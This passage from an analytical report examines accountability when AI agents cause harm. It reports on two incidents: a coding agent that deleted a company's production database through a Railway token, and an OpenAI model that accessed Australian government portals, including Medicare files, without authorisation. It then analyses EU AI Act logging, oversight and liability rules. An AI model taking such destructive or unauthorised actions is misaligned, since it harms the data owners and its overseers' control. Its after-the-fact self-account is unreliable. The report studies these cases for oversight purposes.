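Several of these precautions would each have prevented the loss, so Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution would give a high value to more than one party. Looking for the decisive error would help even less, because it would identify the search for a token or the deletion request and miss PocketOS's decision to store the token and Railway's decision to delete without delay, both made before the run.

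### What the agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied by quoting a rule against guessing and admitting that it had broken it. It also admitted that it had run a destructive action nobody requested and had not read Railway's documentation first. Crane presents this reply as a written confession. The Verge, in a short item titled *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot.

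Experiments on stated reasoning support this caution, since a model's later account is a reconstruction from the transcript. The reply still contains claims that PocketOS could check, some much more easily than others:

| Claim in the agent's reply | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The trace, including every message from the user |
| The agent's instructions forbade the action | The full prompt that Cursor sent to the model |
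| The agent had not read Railway's documentation | The list of pages and files it opened |
| It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Any reasoning recorded before the request, and replays with a changed prompt |

The claim about instructions is not straightforward. The rule quoted most fully in the reply forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, so a deletion request to a hosting company is not a git command. To cover this gap, the reply contains the argument that deleting a database is far worse. Crane says that the rules the agent mentioned are consistent with Cursor's instructions and his company's own. If neither set of instructions mentioned databases, their wording may have contributed to the deletion, and both companies could improve it.

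The claim about staging is the only one that would explain the deletion, and it is plausible, but a model could produce the same sentence by reading the transcript and looking for a likely mistake. PocketOS could test the claim by replaying the run from just before the request, against a test copy, with one added line stating that the volume also serves the live system. If the agent no longer requested the deletion, that would be real support for the explanation. PocketOS could also give the model an altered transcript in which the user had ordered the deletion, and ask the same question. If the model still apologised for acting without permission, Crane could learn very little from its first apology.

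People give weight to a human confession partly because the person remembers the act and stands to lose something by admitting it. Neither is true of the agent. Crane's argument doesn't depend on the agent's reply, because the deletion request and the prompt together are enough to establish whether the agent acted against written rules.

### What Railway restored and changed

Railway gave its account in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered all the data in PocketOS's database. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in addition to the backups that customers set up. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, so Crane reasonably believed, from what he could see, that they were gone.

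The agent sent its request to Railway through an older route that automated scripts use. The request carried a valid token, so Railway treated it like any other authorised request, just as C did with the call for the refund. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the older route took effect immediately.

Crane's post ends with five demands for the industry. Railway's answers to them are mixed:

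| What Crane asked for | What Railway did or said |
|---|---|
| A confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone | Added no such step, but made every deletion reversible for 48 hours |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Said that narrower tokens existed; promised to make the choice clearer |
| Backups stored away from the data | Said that off-site copies existed; now also delays the deletion of customers' backups |
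| Published recovery times | Announced none in Abdelwahab's post |
| Protection that doesn't rely on instructions to the model | The 48-hour delay applies whatever the agent's instructions are |

The delay was still in force in August. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another forum thread, a user was trying to delete an unwanted volume, and Railway replied automatically that nobody could shorten the 48-hour delay.

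For agents, delaying a deletion is probably better than requiring confirmation, because an agent with the right access may confirm its own request. But a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes, whereas a company that deletes an archive by mistake might not notice for months. A delay also can't undo the disclosure of data that someone has already read.

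Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest access. They may both be partly right. The narrower tokens work in fewer places, but Abdelwahab doesn't say that they have fewer powers there. PocketOS could have chosen a token for one project, but that token might still have been able to delete the project's database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

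Tom's Hardware reads the post as an admission of some fault. The post is also partly an advertisement, since Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent and MCP server. Abdelwahab says an agent can't "go rogue" through the server because the server's tools are predefined. A fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong time, as E's agent did when it paid the refund.

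### An OpenAI model in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI says the model was supposed to use published statistics. It had difficulty finding the figure and then accessed files in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that it should not have accessed.

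OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare case at the time. In July, its agents breached Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of that breach only a week later. The company then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare case in August.

In November, the government tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, adds the agency's contacts with the Australian Signals Directorate and OpenAI.

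| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between 4 and 5 am | The model enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
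| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal and informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Many reports put the delay at 84 days, including Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That is the difference between the date of entry in American time and the date of the email in Australian time. With both dates in the same time zone, the delay was 83 days.

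The two parts of the delay have different causes. OpenAI had a record of the run for up to 54 days before it found the incident in it, then knew about the incident for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. According to Bot Mutiny, the government minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and says Altman didn't mention the incident. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

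The government was also slow. The email went unread for about a day and a half and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency waited 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, has sections on how agencies escalate reports and share information, and on reporting obligations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted every recommendation, though the review creates no new reporting duty.

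### What OpenAI and the government agree on

Both sides agree that an OpenAI model reached non-public material in the portal, that there is no evidence it accessed anyone's medical records, and that the notice came too late. Albanese said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

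An apparent disagreement between Albanese and OpenAI came from differences between OpenAI's own accounts. On 24 September, Albanese said that the model had written files to an internal server, and Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI's email to the agency two weeks earlier had mentioned a small test file, and its statement of 28 September acknowledged that the model had written files.

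OpenAI also changed its account of a more serious matter, whether the model had accessed credentials. Its email reported no evidence that the model had, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that received only the first version would have little reason to change its passwords. Unless OpenAI corrected the point privately, Services Australia had the wrong information for 18 days. OpenAI had delayed the notice to give a fuller account, but the notice was still wrong about the credentials, so the delay seems to have done little to make it more accurate.

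Albanese and OpenAI still describe the event differently. Albanese called it a hack. He told Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), states that its models accessed the websites in ways they were "not authorised to". Kwon's opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), instead used the words "not directed to". He also called the breaches accidental and not very sophisticated.

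The choice of words affects accountability. "Not directed to" describes OpenAI's instructions to its model. A portal's owner is more interested in whether it gave permission, which a model can exceed whether or not anyone directed it to. The government is investigating whether the access broke Australian law.

The extent of the incident also became clear only gradually. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, a crime statistics office in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, although it had found all four cases in mid-August. The cases were not equally serious, as OpenAI says that the agents' attempts to get past access controls at the institute failed and that the material they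 downloaded appears to have been public. After its first article on the affair, Bot Mutiny published another about a sixth Australian government site.

### Why one victim knew at once and the other did not

Crane learned of the deletion immediately because his own company ran the agent and his customers' data disappeared. Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's training run, and reading or copying files doesn't disrupt a portal, so the agency depended on OpenAI to find and report the incident.

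The Medicare case involved far fewer companies. OpenAI made the model, ran it and kept the records, and it accepted responsibility once the case was public. Nobody had to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the control software or a token. Having one company in charge made it much easier to say who was responsible, but it didn't help the agency learn of the incident. At PocketOS, everyone knew about the deletion within a day, but four parties could still plausibly blame one another.

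This fits the argument that having several suppliers makes accountability harder, but two cases can't prove it, because the incidents differ in too many other ways, such as how visible the damage was and whether the victim was also the deployer. They do show that good records are not enough. OpenAI had kept enough to reconstruct the run two months later, but nobody had found the relevant records until the review.

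E's customers would be in the same position as Services Australia. If D's agent used a customer's purchase history for a purpose she had not agreed to, she would notice nothing different in her dealings with the shop. She would learn of the misuse only if D found it and told E, and E then told her. Each company could wait for a complete investigation before passing the information on.

A promise to report incidents within days would have shortened only part of the delay. Pearlman reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days. Such a deadline starts only when a company finds the incident, and OpenAI took several weeks to find the Medicare case.

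### What the two cases are evidence of

PocketOS's case shows that an agent can find a token made for one purpose and use it for another, and that the company receiving the request may see nothing unusual. This risk stopped being hypothetical in April, so E now has a good reason to check which files its own agent can read, what each token in them permits, and whether C can reverse a payment.

The incidents say much less about how often such things happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programming agents run 10 million sessions in a month. If one session in 100,000 ends in a serious deletion and one deletion in 50 becomes public, the public hears of

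10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/50 = 2

cases. If deletions are ten times as common but only one in 500 becomes public, the public also hears of two. E can't tell from the number of reports which of these is closer to the truth.

Many cases probably stay private. The PocketOS story spread because its founder wrote a dramatic post about it, and most companies that lose data have little wish to publicize it. The Medicare case came to light only because a different breach led OpenAI to search its old runs. Dividing the known Australian cases by the billions of runs in that search does not show that such behaviour is extremely rare. Many of those runs may have had no opportunity to enter a portal, and the count of cases was incomplete, since OpenAI went on reporting them after its first apology.

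The reports also don't show how an agent usually behaves, because neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes any repeat runs. The deletion may have been the agent's normal response to a credential mismatch, or something it would do once in a thousand attempts. PocketOS would need to know which before deciding whether to keep using the agent.

Incident databases can also keep early reports after the facts change. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes a news report that the deletion wiped out months of customers' records. The report dates from before Railway recovered the data. The OECD's entry, which has an AI-written summary, still lists "significant data loss". The businesses lost access to their records on a busy Saturday, but a researcher who added up permanent losses from these two databases would count data that PocketOS now has back.

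## Legal analysis: duties to keep records and liability for harm

The law can require companies to keep records before anything goes wrong and decide who pays for harm afterwards. Of these two, the European Union's AI Act mainly covers record-keeping. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, sets some of the rules on who pays.

Some claims about these laws carry more weight than others. An enacted article binds everyone within its scope, but its meaning for agents may stay unclear until a court or regulator applies it. A ruling settles one dispute and may not bind other courts. A scholar's reading is a prediction of what courts will decide. Nannini and colleagues report that authorities had announced no enforcement action under the AI Act by early 2026, so most statements about how the Act applies to agents are still predictions.

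### Who has which role in the refund

The AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks) are enough to cover agents. The rules for both therefore apply to agents.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definitions of the main roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system.

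In the refund example, A is the provider of a general-purpose model. If B sells a finished refund agent under its own name, B is the provider of the system and E is the deployer. If E assembles the system from parts and runs it under its own name, E is both provider and deployer. D is the provider of its fraud-checking agent. C sells ordinary payment software and has none of these roles.

The boundaries of a system can also be unclear. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that delegates to three others could count as one AI system or four, depending on whether anyone sells the other three separately. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls real supply chains "far more complex and dynamic" than the Act's fixed roles. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes separate categories for companies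 that adapt a model and companies that integrate it into a product. B would fit the second category, which the Act lacks.

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and the refund agent is not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list customer-service agents that process refunds as subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, and as high-risk only if they feed into decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. D's agent is probably not high-risk either, because the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Since 2 August 2026, the system has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but the Act does not require anyone to log why it paid 400 euros.

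Data protection law imposes further duties. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. The authority holds the company that determines the purpose of the processing responsible, however autonomous the agent. It says an agent's memory should be separated by user and by activity, with strict limits on how long notes are kept. It also advises against letting an agent combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and actions that affect people without human oversight. E's agent comes close to this combination, since it reads a stranger's message, looks up her purchases and decides whether to pay her.

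### The same companies in a hiring agent

Suppose E also uses an agent to fill warehouse jobs. The agent reads CVs, ranks the applicants and drafts rejections. B sells the agent under its own name, and it runs on A's model. D supplies another agent that checks employment histories. The technology is much the same as in the refund system, but the Act lists screening job applicants as high-risk, so B becomes the provider of a high-risk system and E becomes its deployer.

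E could take over B's role without intending to. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If E bought B's refund agent and had it rank applicants instead, E would have to meet the provider's obligations.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 sets out the help E could then expect. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But B owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in B's terms could therefore leave E to meet all of the duties without B's help.

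### Logs, instructions, oversight and monitoring

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation. Only certain biometric systems have a minimum list of what to record, which includes the start and end of each use. For a hiring agent, traceability must be at a level "appropriate to the intended purpose".

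Nannini and colleagues read Article 12 as requiring a provider to be able to reconstruct why an agent chose one tool over another or abandoned a plan. They conclude that none of the common frameworks for building agents produces adequate audit trails. The text requires a record of relevant events, which does not clearly include the agent's reasons. A court might well accept a log of each CV, tool call, reply and ranking. The experiments on explanations found that even a complete trace may not show which item influenced the result, so if Article 12 required proof of causes, few systems built on language models could comply.

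Other articles require B and E to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. Possibly neither of them controls D's record of how it checked an applicant's employment history. Six months is also a short time for a job applicant to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). B has to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits and explain how to collect and interpret its logs. If D's agent returns "history confirmed" after checking only the last two employers, B should say so in the instructions to E. Information of this kind was missing when A's model treated "low risk" as permission to pay. The instructions go to E, not to the applicant, but Article 86 separately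 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits and being able to override or stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues infer that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough when it is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

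A recruiter who sees only the 20 best-ranked of 500 applicants is in that position. E could have the agent hold its rejections until someone has reviewed a sample. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the actions that depend on the one under review, so the agent could keep arranging interviews in the meantime.

After the sale, Article 72 requires B to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes its interaction with other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The Commission's *Recital 155* adds "other devices and software", which would include ordinary tools such as C's. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose but don't create duties of their own. Neither provision gives B a right to see D's internal records.

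This kind of monitoring can reveal problems that no single trace shows. Suppose the agent recommends 60 of 200 men for interview and 40 of 200 women with similar qualifications. Each rejection may look reasonable on its own, and the difference appears only when B or E compares all 400 cases.

Unlawful discrimination of this kind would probably count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must then report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Because that period starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, a similar deadline would not have made OpenAI find the Medicare breach any sooner.

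### When changing behaviour becomes a modification

Before selling the hiring agent, B has to carry out a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. For most systems of this kind, B can do this itself. A later change is a *substantial modification* if it satisfies both parts of the definition in Article 3:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
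2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The definition works well when B releases a new version on a known date, but less well when an agent's behaviour changes while its program stays the same. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations, which the hiring agent can illustrate.

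If the agent picks from a documented list of tools or looks up a document, B could have anticipated and tested this behaviour, and nothing has been modified. If the agent's model keeps training on E's hiring decisions, the change may be substantial unless B planned for it in the assessment. The hardest case is gradual drift, as when stored notes made late refunds more likely. A year of notes about candidates whom managers liked might lead the hiring agent to prefer people from two particular employers, even though no one had retrained the model or released an update.

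B can't test every possible course of events beforehand. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent with k tools can take up to kⁿ different paths in n steps. With 10 tools and 6 steps, that is up to a million paths, not counting differences in what the agent reads or writes. The law is built around discrete events and doesn't fit continuous change, which they call the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The EU test for software changes comes from rules designed for firmware updates and patches.

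Article 25 doesn't settle who counts as the provider when another supplier's change affects a high-risk system. Suppose A replaces the model behind its online service, and the hiring agent's rankings change noticeably. B did not plan this change and may not know about it. The article makes any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, so on a literal reading A could take over B's obligations. A would reply that it changed its own model and not B's system.

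### Can a drifting agent comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements". They argue that a provider must show that its system stays within the limits it assessed, which requires comparing the system's present behaviour with its behaviour at the time of the assessment. A provider that can't detect or describe the drift can't make this comparison, so it can't show compliance with the rules on accuracy, logging, oversight and monitoring.

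The argument is convincing for drift that is "untraceable", but it doesn't show that every agent whose behaviour drifts is unlawful. The paper gives no estimate of how many agents drift without their providers being able to tell. It also describes how providers can comply, by taking dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original results, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. In the hiring example, B could run the same 1,000 test applications every month and check whether the rankings had changed.

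According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standards specify performance measures and do not require determinism, so B only has to show that variation stays within the range it assessed. B would need to repeat the tests after every change by A or D.

The word "currently" was also premature, because the requirements were not yet binding when Nannini and colleagues wrote it in April 2026. Elsewhere, their paper gave the starting date as August 2026, which the EU has since postponed. The requirements will apply to an agent that screens applicants from 2 December 2027, so until then B can sell one without meeting them. Data protection and discrimination law already apply.

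Article 111, a transitional rule, weakens the argument further by exempting most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring agent put on the market in November 2027, even if its behaviour gradually drifts. It is doubtful that accumulating stored notes changes a system's "design", so the agents that most concern Nannini and colleagues might stay exempt the longest.

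### Do tool suppliers have to cooperate?

Nannini and colleagues also argue that the Act cannot compel cooperation from toolmakers that an agent selects while running. Their claim that makers of third-party tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories is too strong. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list, which removes any doubt about A.

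The duty applies to both sides, so D can't refuse an agreement simply because it is not the provider of B's hiring agent. CERRE likewise reads the article as covering suppliers of inputs in general. The article uses "shall", which is binding, while Recital 88 only encourages cooperation, as Nannini and colleagues correctly note. Under the recital, suppliers "should" provide information by written agreement (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*).

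The duty is still weak in practice. Article 25(4) doesn't set a minimum for what D must disclose, and Recital 88 lets suppliers protect their trade secrets. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model contract terms. The Act's penalties, as adopted in 2024, apply to "operators", a defined group that includes providers and deployers but not a company that only supplies a tool. A regulator could therefore act more easily against B than against C, so if C refused to sign, B would probably have to find another calendar or payment tool.

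The second claim is stronger, because an agent can hardly negotiate a written agreement with a toolmaker during a run. Many such tools are also exempt from Article 25(4) because they are offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. Recital 89 only encourages their developers to publish good documentation. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those that anyone can download.

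Together, these rules give B a strong reason to restrict a high-risk agent to tools whose suppliers have signed an agreement and open-source tools that B has checked itself. If the agent could use any tool it found, B would lack the information it needs for its own assessment. The Act therefore puts pressure on the provider that lets the agent choose its tools, even when the Act can't reach the toolmaker.

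### New dates, unfinished standards and little guidance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason.

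*Harmonised standards* translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The two drafts that matter most for records are prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which details which events to log. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation, and the European standards bodies were aiming to complete the set of standards in the last quarter of that year.

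Finished standards may still leave gaps for systems like E's. Nannini and colleagues find that the drafts do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers for itself. B would have to write its own specifications for these and defend them without a presumption of conformity. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not fill the gaps, because that standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to other people.

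The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary", but some official guidance now exists. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that the final guidelines on Article 50, which concern matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, include wording specifically about agents. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on the harder questions of the supply chain and substantial modification. The Commission must also adopt guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027, which would give B three months to use it before the duties begin.

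### Liability for defective software

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to people who are harmed. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025. The new Product Liability Directive remains, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Covington (2025), a law firm, notes that the directive now clearly covers software and AI. The firm, which advises companies on such claims, also expects more of them.

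The directive would not help E recover its 400 euros. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself. This excludes a company such as PocketOS and an applicant whom the hiring agent unfairly rejected.

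*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al.) gives the example of a financial agent whose advice, based on outdated data, loses a client money. The paper lists this as a case of strict liability under the directive, but that is doubtful because the client's loss is purely financial. The client would probably need a claim in contract or negligence, or under financial services law.

A better example is a personal assistant that B sells to consumers to organise their files at home, using A's model and C's online storage. Suppose it permanently deletes a customer's family photographs. Under the directive, B is the manufacturer of the product. A's model and C's service can be *components*, because the definition includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work.

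A component maker is liable alongside B if its component was defective, B controlled its integration into the product, and the defect made the whole product defective. The customer can claim the full loss from any liable company without having to work out whose part made the decisive error. The companies then settle their shares among themselves.

This also covers cases where every part passes its audit but the combination fails. If A's model and C's storage both worked as specified and B combined them badly, B is liable for the product as a whole. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. For an injured customer, holding the manufacturer liable for the whole product is a more practical answer to the problem of many hands than working out how much each party contributed to the harm.

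Tools that the agent finds for itself are again harder to classify. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. If the assistant picked an unknown storage tool from a registry, that tool might therefore not count as a component under B's control. The customer could still argue that an assistant that stores photographs with an unknown tool is itself defective.

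### Evidence and presumptions

The customer rarely has the records. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Another law firm's account, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, explains that courts must be able to order a company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. A company may have to compile and organise its records, so B could not just hand over thousands of pages of raw traces. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

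The directive shifts some of the burden of proof. A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

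These rules make good records of an agent's actions more valuable to the company that holds them. A trace and replays could help B show that the assistant worked properly and that the customer ordered the deletion. If B kept no trace, the outcome is less certain, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The customer might then rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

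Nannini and colleagues predict that courts will treat a breach of the AI Act as strong evidence of a defect. The directive presumes a defect if the breached rule was meant to prevent the harm in question. This link will matter little at first, because the high-risk duties start almost a year after the directive applies. Even then, they will not cover a personal assistant that sorts photographs, because it is not high-risk.

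The directive needs national laws to give it effect, and many countries were slow to prepare them. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that misses the deadline she would have to rely on the old rules, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

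National laws will also differ. The directive lets manufacturers avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may restrict this defence. Finland excludes it, while Germany largely keeps it. A manufacturer might argue that an agent's unexpected behaviour was an undiscoverable defect, so someone whose photographs were deleted could find it easier to get compensation in Finland than in Germany. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive.

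### Rulings and statutes outside the EU

Courts elsewhere have dealt with related disputes, but none of the sources below settles how to divide a loss among the suppliers of one agent system.

| Source | Kind of authority | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | Decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia | The airline had to pay for its chatbot's false statement | Whether the chatbot's supplier owed the airline anything |
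| *Mobley v. Workday* (rulings of 2024 and 2025) | Preliminary rulings of a US federal court | A supplier of screening software can face discrimination claims | Whether the software discriminated |
| AB 316 (in force since January 2026) | California statute | Defendants can't argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously | How several defendants share the loss |
| Recommendation 22 (November 2026) | Advice of an Australian parliamentary committee | Nothing binding | Which person or company should answer |

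*Moffatt* is the case closest to E's business. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

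If E's agent promised a late refund and E then refused to pay it, a customer could make a similar argument. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information but took no action. Accountability in a case like this doesn't depend on a trace. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal could still decide because it was enough that the statement appeared on the airline's website and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

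*Mobley* concerns Workday, a supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him, once within an hour in the middle of the night. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, the court allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. The court relied on the allegation that the software helped decide whom to reject, rather than only applying an employer's criteria as a spreadsheet would. In May 2025, the court let Mobley notify other older applicants that they could join his age-discrimination claim.

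These rulings took Mobley's allegations as a starting point and did not decide whether they were true. If courts eventually accept the theory, both B and E could be directly liable under US law for the hiring agent's decisions. The theory would be much harder to apply to A, which supplies a general model and has no part in choosing E's staff, or to C, whose tool only books interviews.

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault. If D's agent produced a wrong fraud score, D could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that E should never have treated the score as an approval.

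Australia's Joint Select Committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the committee stated in Recommendation 22 that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks that those people or companies would otherwise be responsible for. The recommendation has much the same aim as AB 316, but it is advice to the government and does not change anyone's liability. Neely infers that companies should treat the quality of their records as their own problem.

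That problem remains for E whichever of these approaches a country adopts. The 400 euros it lost are a business loss, so a claim against B or D would depend mainly on their contracts. E would have to prove that one of them broke a contractual promise, without the presumptions that help consumers under the directive. If the contract doesn't give E access to D's records, E would have to rely on its national court's ordinary rules on evidence, which could easily cost more than 400 euros.

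## Tests of proposed remedies: shared records, identity and signed provenance

A contract that gives E access to D's records helps little if E can't match them with its own. Other remedies deal with two related gaps. C can't tell whose agent is calling or within what limits, and E can't prove later that nobody has altered a record.

### A record that five companies could share

To make the refund traceable, B's software would create one identifier at the start of the run and send it with every request. Each company would store the identifier in its own log. B's entry for step 4, the payment, might look like this (the values are invented):

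```json
{"trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
 "step": 4, "follows_step": 3,
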